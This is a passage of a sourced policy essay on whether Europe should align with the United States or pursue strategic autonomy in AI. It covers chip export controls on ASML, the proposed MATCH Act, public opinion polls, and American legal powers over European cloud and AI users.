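# Europe between the United States and China in AI: alignment or strategic autonomy

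## What do the two sides want, and who in Europe holds each view?

European governments and companies rely heavily on American artificial intelligence, and they disagree on how to respond. Some want to act with the United States against China in AI and chips. Others want Europe to build enough of its own capacity to decide case by case. The disagreement began in defence policy, long before it involved AI. It intensified in June 2026, when the White House restricted foreign access to the most advanced models from the American developer Anthropic.

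Europe has a near-monopoly at the start of the AI supply chain but not much at the end. The chain starts with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, which the most advanced chips require. It also leads in the older DUV machines, which print most other chips, though Nikon and Canon of Japan compete with it there. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. The chips go into data centres, where Europe relies on the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold around 65–70% of European cloud infrastructure, according to Synergy Research Group figures that the Oxford Internet Institute cites. The chain ends with AI models. American labs build the strongest frontier models, meaning the most capable in existence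 at a given time. Chinese labs build the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, in France. In July 2026 the European Commission acknowledged that developers outside the EU produce most frontier capabilities, as Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* recounts.

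Strategic autonomy is Europe's ability to decide and act on its own interests without needing another power's consent. Technological sovereignty applies this to technology and means control over the chips, data centres, software and models Europe relies on. Atlanticism is the view that Europe's security and prosperity rest on close alignment with the United States. Equidistance means keeping the same political distance from Washington and Beijing, and is mostly a term critics use for the position of the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

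People who favour sovereignty differ in how much of it they want. *Understanding Digital Sovereignty in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* says sovereignty implies that the EU can act as a "first-class participant" in the global digital economy and control its own digital future. That seems to require strong European firms at most steps of the supply chain. The Oxford Internet Institute emphasises the ability to choose. No single gatekeeper could stop people from using printing or email, but access to frontier AI depends on a few chokepoints that somebody controls. On this view, a country might be sovereign enough with foreign suppliers, provided it had more than one and a fallback.

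### Macron's case

Macron set out his position most fully in an interview, published in English by Worldcrunch, on his way home from a state visit to China in April 2023. He argued mainly that Europe needs time to build its own infrastructure in critical fields where it has none, including AI, energy, defence and social networks. Without that infrastructure, a country has no choice at critical moments. Building it takes years and a great deal of money, and a confrontation between the United States and China over Taiwan would use up the time and money Europe needs. Europeans would then become "vassals", when a few more years could have made them a "third superpower". He concluded that Europe should not let an American agenda or a Chinese overreaction set its pace on Taiwan.

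Macron's argument did not depend on who was in the White House. He described Joe Biden, then president, as a committed democrat who knew and loved Europe, but said that both American parties put American interests first and China second, and that everything else mattered less to them. He admitted that the war in Ukraine had made Europe more dependent on American energy, and that its arms makers were too fragmented and too slow to meet demand, which is why Poland was buying from South Korea. Still, he said that the "ideological battle" was won, and cited the European Chips Act among the first building blocks of strategic autonomy.

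Macron rejects the label of equidistance because he sees autonomy as Europe making its own decisions, however close they are to Washington's. In the interview, he defined strategic autonomy as "having convergent views with the United States" while keeping a European strategy on Ukraine, China and sanctions. The Élysée said the same week that France was not equidistant between the two powers, since the United States was an ally with shared values. In Singapore in May 2025, Macron again called the United States a friend and ally, and described China as a friend with which France cooperates and sometimes competes.

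Michigan Public (2023) reported that the interview caused consternation on both sides of the Atlantic. Critics cared more about its effect than about Macron's definitions. Experts cited in Ifri's *Does Macron's stance on Taiwan weaken G7 deterrence against China?* thought it might weaken American-led deterrence. Beijing has less reason to hold back if it expects Europe to stay out. According to Politico's report, which the political scientist Daniel Drezner reproduced in *Macron is Macroning Again*, Xi Jinping and the Chinese Communist Party had enthusiastically endorsed strategic autonomy. Marco Rubio, then a senator, said that if Europe would not take sides over Taiwan, perhaps America should leave Ukraine to the Europeans. A senior French diplomat told Reuters (2023) that Macron made no apology and that his position on Taiwan and China had not changed.

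The deterrence objection is serious when applied to Taiwan but much weaker against European data centres, because a government could build its own computing capacity and still promise to support Washington in a crisis. The interview obscured this by treating the two as one policy.

### The Atlanticist case

Atlanticists base their case on defence. Europe relies on the United States for nuclear deterrence, much of its intelligence and weapons it cannot yet make in large numbers, and no industrial plan will change that within a few years. A government that needs American help against Russia has a strong reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington over China. Mateusz Morawiecki, Poland's prime minister in 2023, answered Macron by proposing a strategic partnership with the United States instead of autonomy from it.

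China's conduct in the war in Ukraine strengthens the argument. In July 2024 NATO's leaders called China a "decisive enabler" of the Russian war effort, citing its exports of components and materials with military uses. If they were right, keeping equal distance from the United States and China would mean treating Europe's main protector the same as a country that supplies its main enemy. The Star's *Most Europeans want to keep same distance between US and China* (2025) reports that in late 2025 EU officials considered relations with Beijing to be at their lowest point, and that they often sought to work with Donald Trump on China policy despite his tariffs.

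No country controls the chip supply chain alone. ASML's machines contain American technology and German optics, and they are of little use for AI without chip designers in California and factories in Taiwan. Restrictions on China work only if the countries that control the key steps act together. Europe's strength in lithography gives it influence within that group, which it could lose by acting as a neutral. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington, makes a related argument for "Pragmatic Digital Sovereignty," in which Europe would make itself indispensable within a shared system. The United States also depends on Europe to some extent already, since the German company SAP is the third-largest software vendor to the US government.

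CEPA also thinks that Europe can neither afford nor achieve full digital sovereignty. Spending figures give this some support. The EU invests about 2.2% of GDP in research and development, against 3.5% in the United States, according to European Investment Bank figures quoted by the Oxford Internet Institute. Money spent on copying American clouds is also unavailable for fields where Europe leads. The International Center for Law & Economics, another American organisation, argues that Europe "cannot procure or certify its way to frontier capability". It would rather see computing capacity on European soil and under European law grow until dependence between allies is mutual. To achieve this, it wants easier grid connections, deeper capital markets and better tax treatment of employee shares.

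ICLE proposes judging a foreign supplier by whether its home state is likely to use the supplier against Europe, and whether the supplier could resist. Atlanticists intend this test to separate American companies from Chinese ones, but since June 2026 it has been harder to argue that American companies pass it.

The defence argument has a similar weak point, because it assumes that alignment brings protection. Jana Kobzová and Paweł Zerka of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a pan-European think tank, report in *Home Alone* (2026) that majorities in all 15 countries they polled in May 2026 thought the United States would not support them if they came under attack. The poll measured belief, and the public may be wrong about what Washington would do. An Atlanticist can also reply that Europe should draw closer to an unreliable protector, at least until it has an alternative.

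### Think tanks and a third position

Kobzová and Zerka themselves favour autonomy. They argue that leaders have public backing to pursue it, and that voters will judge them by results rather than by anti-Trump gestures. Raluca Csernatoni of Carnegie Europe reaches a similar conclusion from a technology policy perspective. In *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025), she calls for more investment, European digital infrastructure and rules for AI with both civilian and military uses, and warns that the EU could lose democratic oversight and credibility through its turn to deregulation.

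Nationality does not determine which side people take. *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, favours a complete set of AI technologies separate from the American and Chinese ones, with Europe as its champion. Ideally, the United States would also be a member, which both Macron and many Atlanticists could accept.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, takes a position between the two camps in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, a September 2026 essay for the French journal Le Grand Continent (Bradford 2026). She starts from the June restrictions, which cut off overnight a model that many European companies had begun to build on. She considers total technological sovereignty an illusion but also rejects vassalage, so she argues that Europe has to find a third way in the AI race. Under selective sovereignty,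 Europe would not try to make everything itself and would have to decide which dependencies it can accept.

The camps are closer on that question than on whether to side with Washington. CEPA's goal of indispensability and the Oxford Internet Institute's goal of being able to choose are both partial forms of sovereignty, but they would direct the money differently. Indispensability favours spending more on what Europe already does well, such as lithography and industrial data, while the ability to choose favours a fallback in cloud and models, where Europe is weakest.

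### Where governments stand

France was long almost alone in wanting strategic autonomy, but in January 2026 La Vie des idées (2026) described the aim as a consensus. Germany's shift contributed most to this change. On the night of the February 2025 federal election, Friedrich Merz, a conservative and long-time Atlanticist, said that Europe must build its independence step by step. In June 2026, days after the restrictions on Anthropic's models, France and Germany jointly called for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris (Euronews, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*, 2026).

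Germany also has more to lose in China than most of its neighbours. China was its largest trading partner from 2016 to 2023, and German carmakers and chemical companies have invested heavily there. In a March 2026 survey for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, 80% of Germans described their country as economically dependent on China, against 67% across the EU. *Europe's Call for Greater Independence* (Kommer, Bohrn and Schmidt, 2026) also reports that 80% of the Germans who saw this dependence wanted to reduce it even at a short-term cost. That may be easier for voters to say than for companies with factories in China. The VivaTech call did not force Berlin to make that choice, because a government can fund European AI without deciding anything about trade with China.

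Poland, the Baltic states and Czechia are closer to Washington, mainly because of Russia. The three Baltic states left Beijing's cooperation forum for Central and Eastern Europe in 2021 and 2022. China blocked Lithuanian goods after Vilnius let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name. In May 2025 the Czech government blamed a hacking group with ties to Chinese intelligence for a campaign against its foreign ministry. Even so, the United States' AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped chip sales to all of these countries while exempting France and Germany. Washington withdrew the rule that May.

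Polish Atlanticism seems to be more about protection in Europe than rivalry with China. In November 2025 the polling firm Cluster17 asked people in nine EU countries what attitude the EU should take towards the American government. In Poland 47% chose alignment, the highest share of the nine, compared with 7% in France. Yet when the same poll offered an alliance with the United States against China, only 21% of Poles chose it, about the same as the 19% in France. The country tables in Le Grand Continent's *Baromètre de l'opinion publique européenne* (2025) suggest why: 77% of Poles saw a high risk of open war with Russia, while 21% saw one with China. A Polish government that backs Washington on chips is therefore probably doing so to secure American protection against Moscow.

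Britain, outside the EU, treats technology and trade separately. It signed a Technology Prosperity Deal centred on AI with the United States in September 2025, and joined Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains. In January 2026 Prime Minister Keir Starmer went to Beijing to seek trade and investment, the first visit by a British prime minister since 2018. Britain can maintain both relationships as long as neither power makes one a condition of the other.

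### What the polls measure

Europeans have lost trust in the United States, and most do not want to join it against China. How strong these views appear depends a good deal on the question asked.

The poll result closest to Macron's position is from Cluster17 in November 2025, when 55% wanted Europe to keep the same distance from both powers. But the question offered an alliance with the United States only "against China", so respondents who valued NATO but did not want a confrontation in Asia had no option that matched their view. Many of them presumably chose equal distance.

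Results vary even more when polls use the word "ally". ECFR's *How Trump is making China great again*, which used a poll from the same month, found that 16% of EU citizens and 25% of Britons considered the United States an ally. By May 2026 ECFR's figure was 11%, down from 22% in November 2024. Half of the respondents instead chose "necessary partner", so most of those who no longer saw the United States as an ally did not see it as an enemy either. Kommer and colleagues asked people to name the EU's most valuable ally, a ranking that a country can top even if few people trust it. The United States still came first with 31%, down from 51% in September 2024.

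The order reverses when polls ask about threats. In March 2026 more Europeans saw the United States as a threat than China, according to bne IntelliNews' *Europeans fear Washington more than Beijing for the first time, Politico reports* (2026). France and Poland were the exceptions among the six countries polled, as The News' *More Europeans see US as threat than China* noted. Cluster17, which also ran this poll, had asked four months earlier who Europe's main adversary was in the technology contest, and 44% said China, 9% the United States and 37% both equally. Trump's threat to annex Greenland and the war in Iran came between the two polls, so the wording explains only part of the difference.

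| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Grand Continent, November 2025 | 9,553 people, 9 EU countries | Which position should Europe take between the great powers? | Same distance 55%; with the US against China 20%; with neither 16%; with China against the US 4% |
| ECFR, November 2025 | 25,949 people, 21 countries worldwide | What is the US to your country? | EU citizens: ally 16%; rival or adversary 20% |
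| Kommer and colleagues, March 2026 | 18,097 people in the EU, 2,050 in the UK | Is it time for Europe to go its own way? | EU: agree 73%; disagree 27% |
| Kommer and colleagues, March 2026 | Same | Who is the EU's most valuable ally? | EU: US 31%; UK 24%; Canada 13%; China 9% |
| bne IntelliNews, March 2026 | 6,698 people, 6 EU countries | Is this country a threat to Europe? | US 36%; China 29% |
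| Kobzová and Zerka, May 2026 | 19,481 people, 15 European countries | What is the US to your country? | Ally 11%; necessary partner about 50%; rival or adversary 25% |

The finding that 73% want Europe to "go its own way" should also be read with care, because the question opened with a reminder of half a century of close cooperation and allowed only agreement or disagreement. In the same survey, 57% supported working with the United States on China, down from 64% six months earlier, so many people must want both. Germans seem to have cooled faster on working with the United States. A Körber-Stiftung survey cited by The Star found that 31% saw the United States as a partner in dealing with China, down from 49% a year before.

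Many Europeans were reluctant to fight alongside America even before Trump's second term. In a 2023 ECFR poll in 11 countries, 62% wanted to stay neutral in a war over Taiwan and 23% wanted to take the American side, as Bermingham reported for the South China Morning Post. Trust in the alliance itself has fallen since then. China has gained little from this in Europe, where 61% of EU citizens view its global influence negatively. It has done better elsewhere, according to Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026), which covers three dozen countries.

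Europeans can also want independence while doubting that the EU can achieve it. Most respondents in ECFR's November 2025 poll doubted that the EU could deal with the United States or China on equal terms. According to ECFR's *The European archipelago*, the people who no longer trust America and those who accept the need for stronger defence overlap only partly. A government that wants autonomy has to win over both groups.

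The majorities are larger on technology. In a Eurobarometer survey of February and March 2026, 85% of EU citizens wanted the EU to give priority to digital services that Europeans develop and control, and 82% wanted less dependence on foreign technology. Support for investing in such services is not confined to France, reaching 94% in Sweden and 92% in Denmark, according to Trindade Pereira (2026) for Euronews. Fewer people, 58%, would switch to an EU provider if it cost slightly more, according to Womandigital's *Digital Decade 2026* (2026). In the autumn survey behind Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Mehrheit der Europäer:innen befürwortet digitale Alternativen aus Europa* (2026), 67% would prefer European AI, social media and cloud services to the ones they use now if the functions were comparable, a condition that is hard to meet for frontier AI.

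## Should Europe restrict technology trade with China when Washington asks?

The United States first raised this question with Europe over 5G mobile networks. From 2018 American officials urged allies to keep out the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, arguing that Beijing could force it to help with espionage or sabotage. In 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned that Washington might share less intelligence with countries that used Huawei's equipment. Excluding Huawei would be expensive because it already supplied many European 4G networks. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, estimated in 2019 that excluding Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese rival, would add €55 billion to the cost of European 5G and delay it by 18 months.

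EU governments responded in January 2020 with a "toolbox" of common measures. They agreed to assess each supplier's risk, restrict high-risk suppliers in sensitive parts such as the network core, and avoid relying on a single vendor. The toolbox was not binding and did not name any company. Sweden excluded Huawei in October 2020, but by June 2023 only ten of the 27 member states had restricted or excluded high-risk suppliers. Germany waited until July 2024 to agree with its operators to remove Chinese components from the core by the end of 2026 and Chinese management software from the rest of the network by the end of 2029. Spain bought Huawei storage for police wiretaps as late as 2025.

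In January 2026 the Commission proposed binding rules in a revised Cybersecurity Act. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove key components made by suppliers on an EU high-risk list. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before the rules can take effect.

Britain moved faster because the United States restricted Huawei's chip supply. In January 2020, Britain gave Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks. In May, the United States barred foreign chipmakers from using American technology to supply the company, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for its equipment. In July, the government ordered Huawei out of 5G by the end of 2027.

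### De-risking, and who decides

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, named Europe's approach in March 2023 when she called for "de-risking", which meant reducing dangerous dependencies on China while continuing to trade with it. The Commission's economic security strategy followed in June and aimed to make European industry more competitive, protect sensitive technology and work with partners. In October the Commission chose advanced chips, AI, quantum technology and biotechnology for the first risk assessments.

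The Commission can assess risks, but national governments decide most of the response. The EU keeps a common list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and each government issues or refuses the export licences. EU law also lets a member state add national controls for public security, as the Netherlands did in 2023. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore goes too far when it argues that the Netherlands cannot control goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international export control regime whose members include Russia. It rightly points out that the EU has no equivalent of the American Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and enforces export controls. Washington therefore presses a single national government when it wants a European machine kept out of China, and China can retaliate against that government.

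The EU–US Trade and Technology Council, founded in 2021, could have spread that pressure. The two sides used it to set up an early warning system for chip shortages and agreed to tell each other about chip subsidies to avoid a subsidy race. They also produced a roadmap for managing AI risks and a shared list of AI definitions. The Council helped coordinate export controls against Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. It had much less influence on controls against China, because Washington negotiated limits on chipmaking tools directly with The Hague and Tokyo. The Council held its sixth ministerial meeting, the last before Donald Trump returned to office, in Leuven in April 2024. His administration dealt with the EU through tariff talks instead, which led to the joint trade statement of August 2025.

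### What ASML may sell

The Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018. Under American pressure, the Dutch government let ASML's export licence lapse in 2019, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

DUV machines also matter for AI. Immersion DUV machines put water between the lens and the silicon wafer, which allows finer patterns. SMIC has used them to make AI processors for Huawei by exposing the same layer of the chip several times. This costs more and produces more defective chips than EUV would.

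In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of American chipmaking tools to advanced Chinese factories, and then persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to adopt controls too. Since September 2023 ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export its NXT:2000i and newer immersion machines. The Dutch government extended this requirement to two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, in September 2024, and to some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. Washington had already claimed control over exports of the two older models to advanced Chinese factories, so the 2024 extension changed little for ASML's sales, but it moved the licensing decision back to the Netherlands.

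Servicing is the largest remaining difference. American toolmakers are barred from maintaining equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies can still do so, even for models they can no longer sell there. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that this matters because ASML and its Japanese counterpart Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in the factories to calibrate machines and swap parts.

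### The MATCH Act

A bipartisan group of American lawmakers wants to close this gap by law. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) set out the plan on 2 April. The government would list "chokepoint" tools that China cannot make, such as immersion DUV machines, and ban their sale or servicing anywhere in China except at factories under American or allied control. It would also cut off all factories run by Huawei and four other Chinese chipmakers. If allies did not match these rules within 150 days, the Commerce Department would apply American controls to their companies through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which Washington claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology.

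That claim is very broad. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) applies it to foreign products with any controlled American content, and even to products containing a chip that was presumably designed or made with American tools. It would probably cover every lithography machine.

The House text is milder in other ways. It allows 240 days, which can be extended once by 60, and expires after five years. It requires a licence for servicing, but Freifeld reported for Reuters in April that officials would no longer have to presume a refusal. A House amendment from June also exempts existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run, which would probably spare the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

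Under the House text, Washington could lift its controls once an ally adopted equivalent ones. If the ally later weakened them, including through lenient licensing, Washington would have to reimpose its own within 60 days. The Dutch government could keep issuing licences, as it did after 2024, but American officials would judge whether it was refusing enough applications.

The MATCH Act was close to passing on 5 December 2026 but was not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it by 36 votes to 8 in April, and a stronger version went into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. The House passed its own defence bill by 216 to 212 in July (ExchangeMonitor, *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding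 the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the final package. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, and that negotiators had kept the 150 days but softened the servicing ban, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines. Congress, which has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, hoped to hold the final vote before the holidays.

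The Dutch foreign ministry objects mainly to the reach of the US MATCH Act. It told Politico that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act over ASML chip tool curbs*). Dutch members of parliament supported the government, and some wanted European measures to protect ASML (快科技, November 2026, *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML*). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, argued that allies should negotiate export controls. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that the White House answered European complaints by describing the bill as an initiative of Congress.

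It is not obvious whose policy Europeans should follow if they want to align with Washington. While Congress was drafting stricter rules on tools, the Trump administration held back new controls and allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to China. CSIS adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements with allies, which makes a deal within 150 days less likely.

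Supporters of the bill reply that diplomacy has had enough time. The United States has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese since the Biden years, and ChinaTalk notes that both already accept American jurisdiction when it helps to stop smuggling. In 1982, when Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline, European governments ordered the companies to carry on, and Reagan gave way within months. ChinaTalk doubts that Europe would resist like this again, because it saw the pipeline as vital to its energy supply, while the MATCH Act threatens the sales of particular companies. This is a fair point about the economics, but it does not answer the Dutch complaint about who decides, which became harder to dismiss after the June restrictions on Anthropic's models.

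### Joining Pax Silica while fighting the bill

On 23 June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led coalition that Britain had already joined. He was in Washington mainly to lobby against the MATCH Act. The Commission signed the same day. Germany and Greece also joined that month, but France did not.

The Netherlands had attended the launch in December 2025 without signing. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that the country wanted to move together with European partners, and that its cabinet hoped to persuade Congress that a reliable partner did not need tighter rules. Days earlier, American officials had accused ASML of letting one of its most advanced machines reach China. ASML denied the accusation, and nobody has published evidence for it.

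The two Dutch positions are compatible because Pax Silica commits its members to coordinate supply chains and reduce their reliance on China, which the EU already wanted to do, while the MATCH Act would let the United States overrule a Dutch licensing decision. Sjoerdsma said in May that "every country is responsible for its own laws," according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*. The Dutch government applied the same principle in late May when it blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, the company that runs the country's digital identity system. This position is close to what Macron means by autonomy, although the Dutch government has usually been among the more Atlanticist in Europe.

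### How much ASML could lose

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 2025. CSIS puts the 2025 share at 27%, Bank of America estimated 29%, and Politico reported nearly a third. Some of these figures probably cover only machines, while others include servicing.

Forecasts of the damage range more widely. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. In January ASML forecast 2026 sales of €34–39 billion. China's share, a fifth, would be roughly $8–9 billion, so the IO+ figure seems to assume that ASML would lose all its Chinese sales. Bank of America expected revenue to fall by 14–15% if ASML could neither sell immersion machines to China nor service them, according to *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?*. JPMorgan estimated a loss of 10% of forecast revenue in 2028.

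The two banks' estimates may be closer than they seem. Bank of America's estimate of ASML's loss is about half of the 29% share of revenue it assumed for China. If that share were 20%, the same proportion would give a loss of 10%, which is JPMorgan's figure. Bank of America's estimate is also gross, meaning it doesn't subtract sales of machines that ASML could redirect to other customers. Those sales could be substantial, since chipmakers elsewhere are expanding for AI. The loss would be smaller still if American officials grant servicing licences. Losing around a tenth of its revenue would hurt ASML but not threaten its survival.

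### Would a ban hold China back?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. The MATCH Act's sponsors believe the opposite. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools China "can't make their own chips" and probably would not for years. Both sides have interests at stake. ASML wants to keep its customers, and American toolmakers want their competitors to face the same restrictions.

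Mast overstates the case, because China already makes large numbers of chips and has bought many foreign chipmaking machines. The House committee on China found that Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from five leading suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, when the main American controls began. Gaps in those controls let China stockpile equipment.

In lithography, though, the evidence mostly favours the sponsors. CSIS estimated in 2026 that Chinese production met about 1% of the country's lithography needs. In December 2025 Beijing told chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. At the end of that month Washington gave Samsung and SK Hynix one-year approvals to bring chipmaking tools into their Chinese plants. CSIS takes the two companies' need for foreign DUV machines as a sign of how much chipmaking in China still depends on foreign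 equipment.

China is also trying to build EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped build a prototype in Shenzhen. Defense Daily's *An Epic Failure and a Major Problem for NATO*, an opinion article, concludes that China can soon make chips that compete with Nvidia's. Reuters was more cautious, reporting that the prototype had produced EUV light but no working chip, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for one. The project weakens Dassen's argument in one respect, because China began the work years before anyone proposed the MATCH Act. A further ban might add money and urgency to the effort, but Beijing would not give it up even if ASML could keep selling DUV machines.

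Dassen's argument is stronger for etching and deposition, the steps that remove and add material on the wafer. ChinaTalk judges Chinese tools for these steps to be at or near the level advanced chips require, so foreign suppliers that left could lose the market for good. But these suppliers are mainly American and Japanese, and ASML's own product is the hardest for China to copy.

The effect of ending servicing is less certain. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk disagrees, since most of the engineers who maintain them in China are Chinese and could work for the factories directly. Spare parts would be harder to find, although a Chinese company, RSLaser, might replace some of the light sources. If DUV machines did fail, China could be unable to make advanced chips for some years, as the ban's sponsors intend, and Beijing would have a strong reason to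 retaliate.

### Retaliation and its costs

Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple, cheap chips for cars and appliances, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia, citing fears that its chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. The government denied acting for Washington, but CSIS attributes the decision partly to American pressure, because the United States had just extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, as Nexperia was.

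Within days, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and Honda halted production in Mexico. China began allowing shipments again in November, after a meeting between Trump and Xi, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. China did not need advanced technology to cause the shortage. Most of the affected companies were outside the Netherlands, and talks between Washington and Beijing did much to end the export ban.

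Beijing has since prepared for more such disputes. In April 2026 it combined its export controls and anti-sanctions rules into one set of supply chain security regulations. When Congress moved in July to put the chip bills into the defence package, Beijing denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Restricting trade with China could also make Europe's own AI plans more expensive. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC depend on ASML's machines, and CSIS warns that cutting the two companies off would worsen a shortage that raised memory prices by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within seven years, which will take a lot of memory.

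The cost of a ban on one type of machine depends mainly on how China responds. Business groups often warn about a much broader break in trade. A 2022 ifo Institute study, commissioned by the Bavarian business association vbw, found that an EU break with China, followed by Chinese retaliation, would cost Germany almost six times as much as Brexit. Economists including Moritz Schularick of the Kiel Institute estimated in 2023 that a sudden end to trade with China would shrink the German economy by about 5% at first and by about 1.5% in the long run. These estimates are a good argument against decoupling, which no EU government proposes, but they are little help in estimating the cost of a narrower ban.

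The division of powers within the EU is hard to defend because the Netherlands decides on ASML's export licences, but German carmakers may suffer the consequences. A joint European decision would make it harder for China or the United States to single out one country. Since 2023, the EU has had an Anti-Coercion Instrument, which allows it to answer economic pressure with tariffs or limits on market access if a qualified majority of governments agrees. The EU could use the instrument against the United States as well as China, but governments that depend on American protection from Russia would be reluctant to vote for using it against Washington.

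## How far can Europe rely on American chips, cloud and AI models?

European governments hesitate to confront Washington partly because their offices, hospitals and companies run largely on American technology. The most widely quoted figures come from *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a 2024 report for the European Commission by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. It found that the EU relied on foreign countries for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. About 70% of foundational AI models since 2017 came from the United States. The largest American cloud providers held roughly two-thirds of the European market, while the largest European provider held 2%.

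The 80% figure includes Asian suppliers, so it overstates dependence on the United States. The cloud figures are more precise. Synergy Research Group found in 2025 that European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and had stayed there since. Their sales roughly tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew about sixfold. In November 2026, Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* still described Amazon, Microsoft and Google as largely dominant. The gap is wider in AI models. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable American models in 2024, 15 Chinese ones and three European ones.

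Draghi thought it was too late for Europe to build challengers to the American cloud giants, because trying would take money from fields where Europe had better prospects. He made an exception for sensitive data, for which he wanted European providers to offer secure services, using American technology if necessary. In AI, he advised Europe to focus on applications in industries where it is already strong, such as cars, robotics and pharmaceuticals. Following this advice would leave Europe quite dependent on American suppliers, which is reasonable only if they stay available.

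### How Washington can reach European users

American law gives Washington two powers over foreign users, which *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) distinguishes. The "kill switch" lets the government cut off a service through export controls or sanctions, and the "long arm" lets it obtain data that an American company holds.

The Commerce Department, which runs US export controls, can forbid the supply of American technology to a country, for a type of use or to a category of people, including everyone of a given nationality. It can also put a single European customer on its Entity List, so that American companies need a licence to supply that customer.

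The Treasury administers sanctions, which usually name a person or organisation that American companies must then stop dealing with. In February 2025 Washington sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister. Khan reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. It corrected this statement after reports that Microsoft had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose its services entirely. Washington later sanctioned several of the court's judges. One of them, Nicolas Guillou of France, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France.

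Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can use a warrant or other legal order to demand data that a provider controls, even if the servers are in Frankfurt. Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without French consent, though he said this had not happened so far. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the American government secretly compel providers to help it monitor foreigners abroad. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 during a dispute in Congress, but Chavez notes that collection under existing certifications can continue into 2027.

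Washington may not need a legal order to cut off a European customer. Rudolph (2025), in *A ‘Kill Switch’ Could Shutter Europe’s Access to US Tech. Here’s How*, points out that a president could threaten the federal contracts of companies that kept serving that customer. Rudolph, a former White House cybersecurity official, expects such a threat to end up in court but thinks it would still push Europeans towards alternatives.

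How quickly a cutoff would hurt Europe depends on the technology. A developer can withdraw an AI model within hours, because the model runs on servers that the developer or its American partners control. Moving an organisation's data and software from one cloud to another can take months or years. An export ban on chips would stop new deliveries and support, but installed chips would keep working, and Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch. A ban would therefore mainly limit growth, as the first American attempt to ration chips showed.

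### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. It wanted to keep advanced AI chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and close allies. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, countries such as China and Russia could buy practically none, and the rest faced limits.

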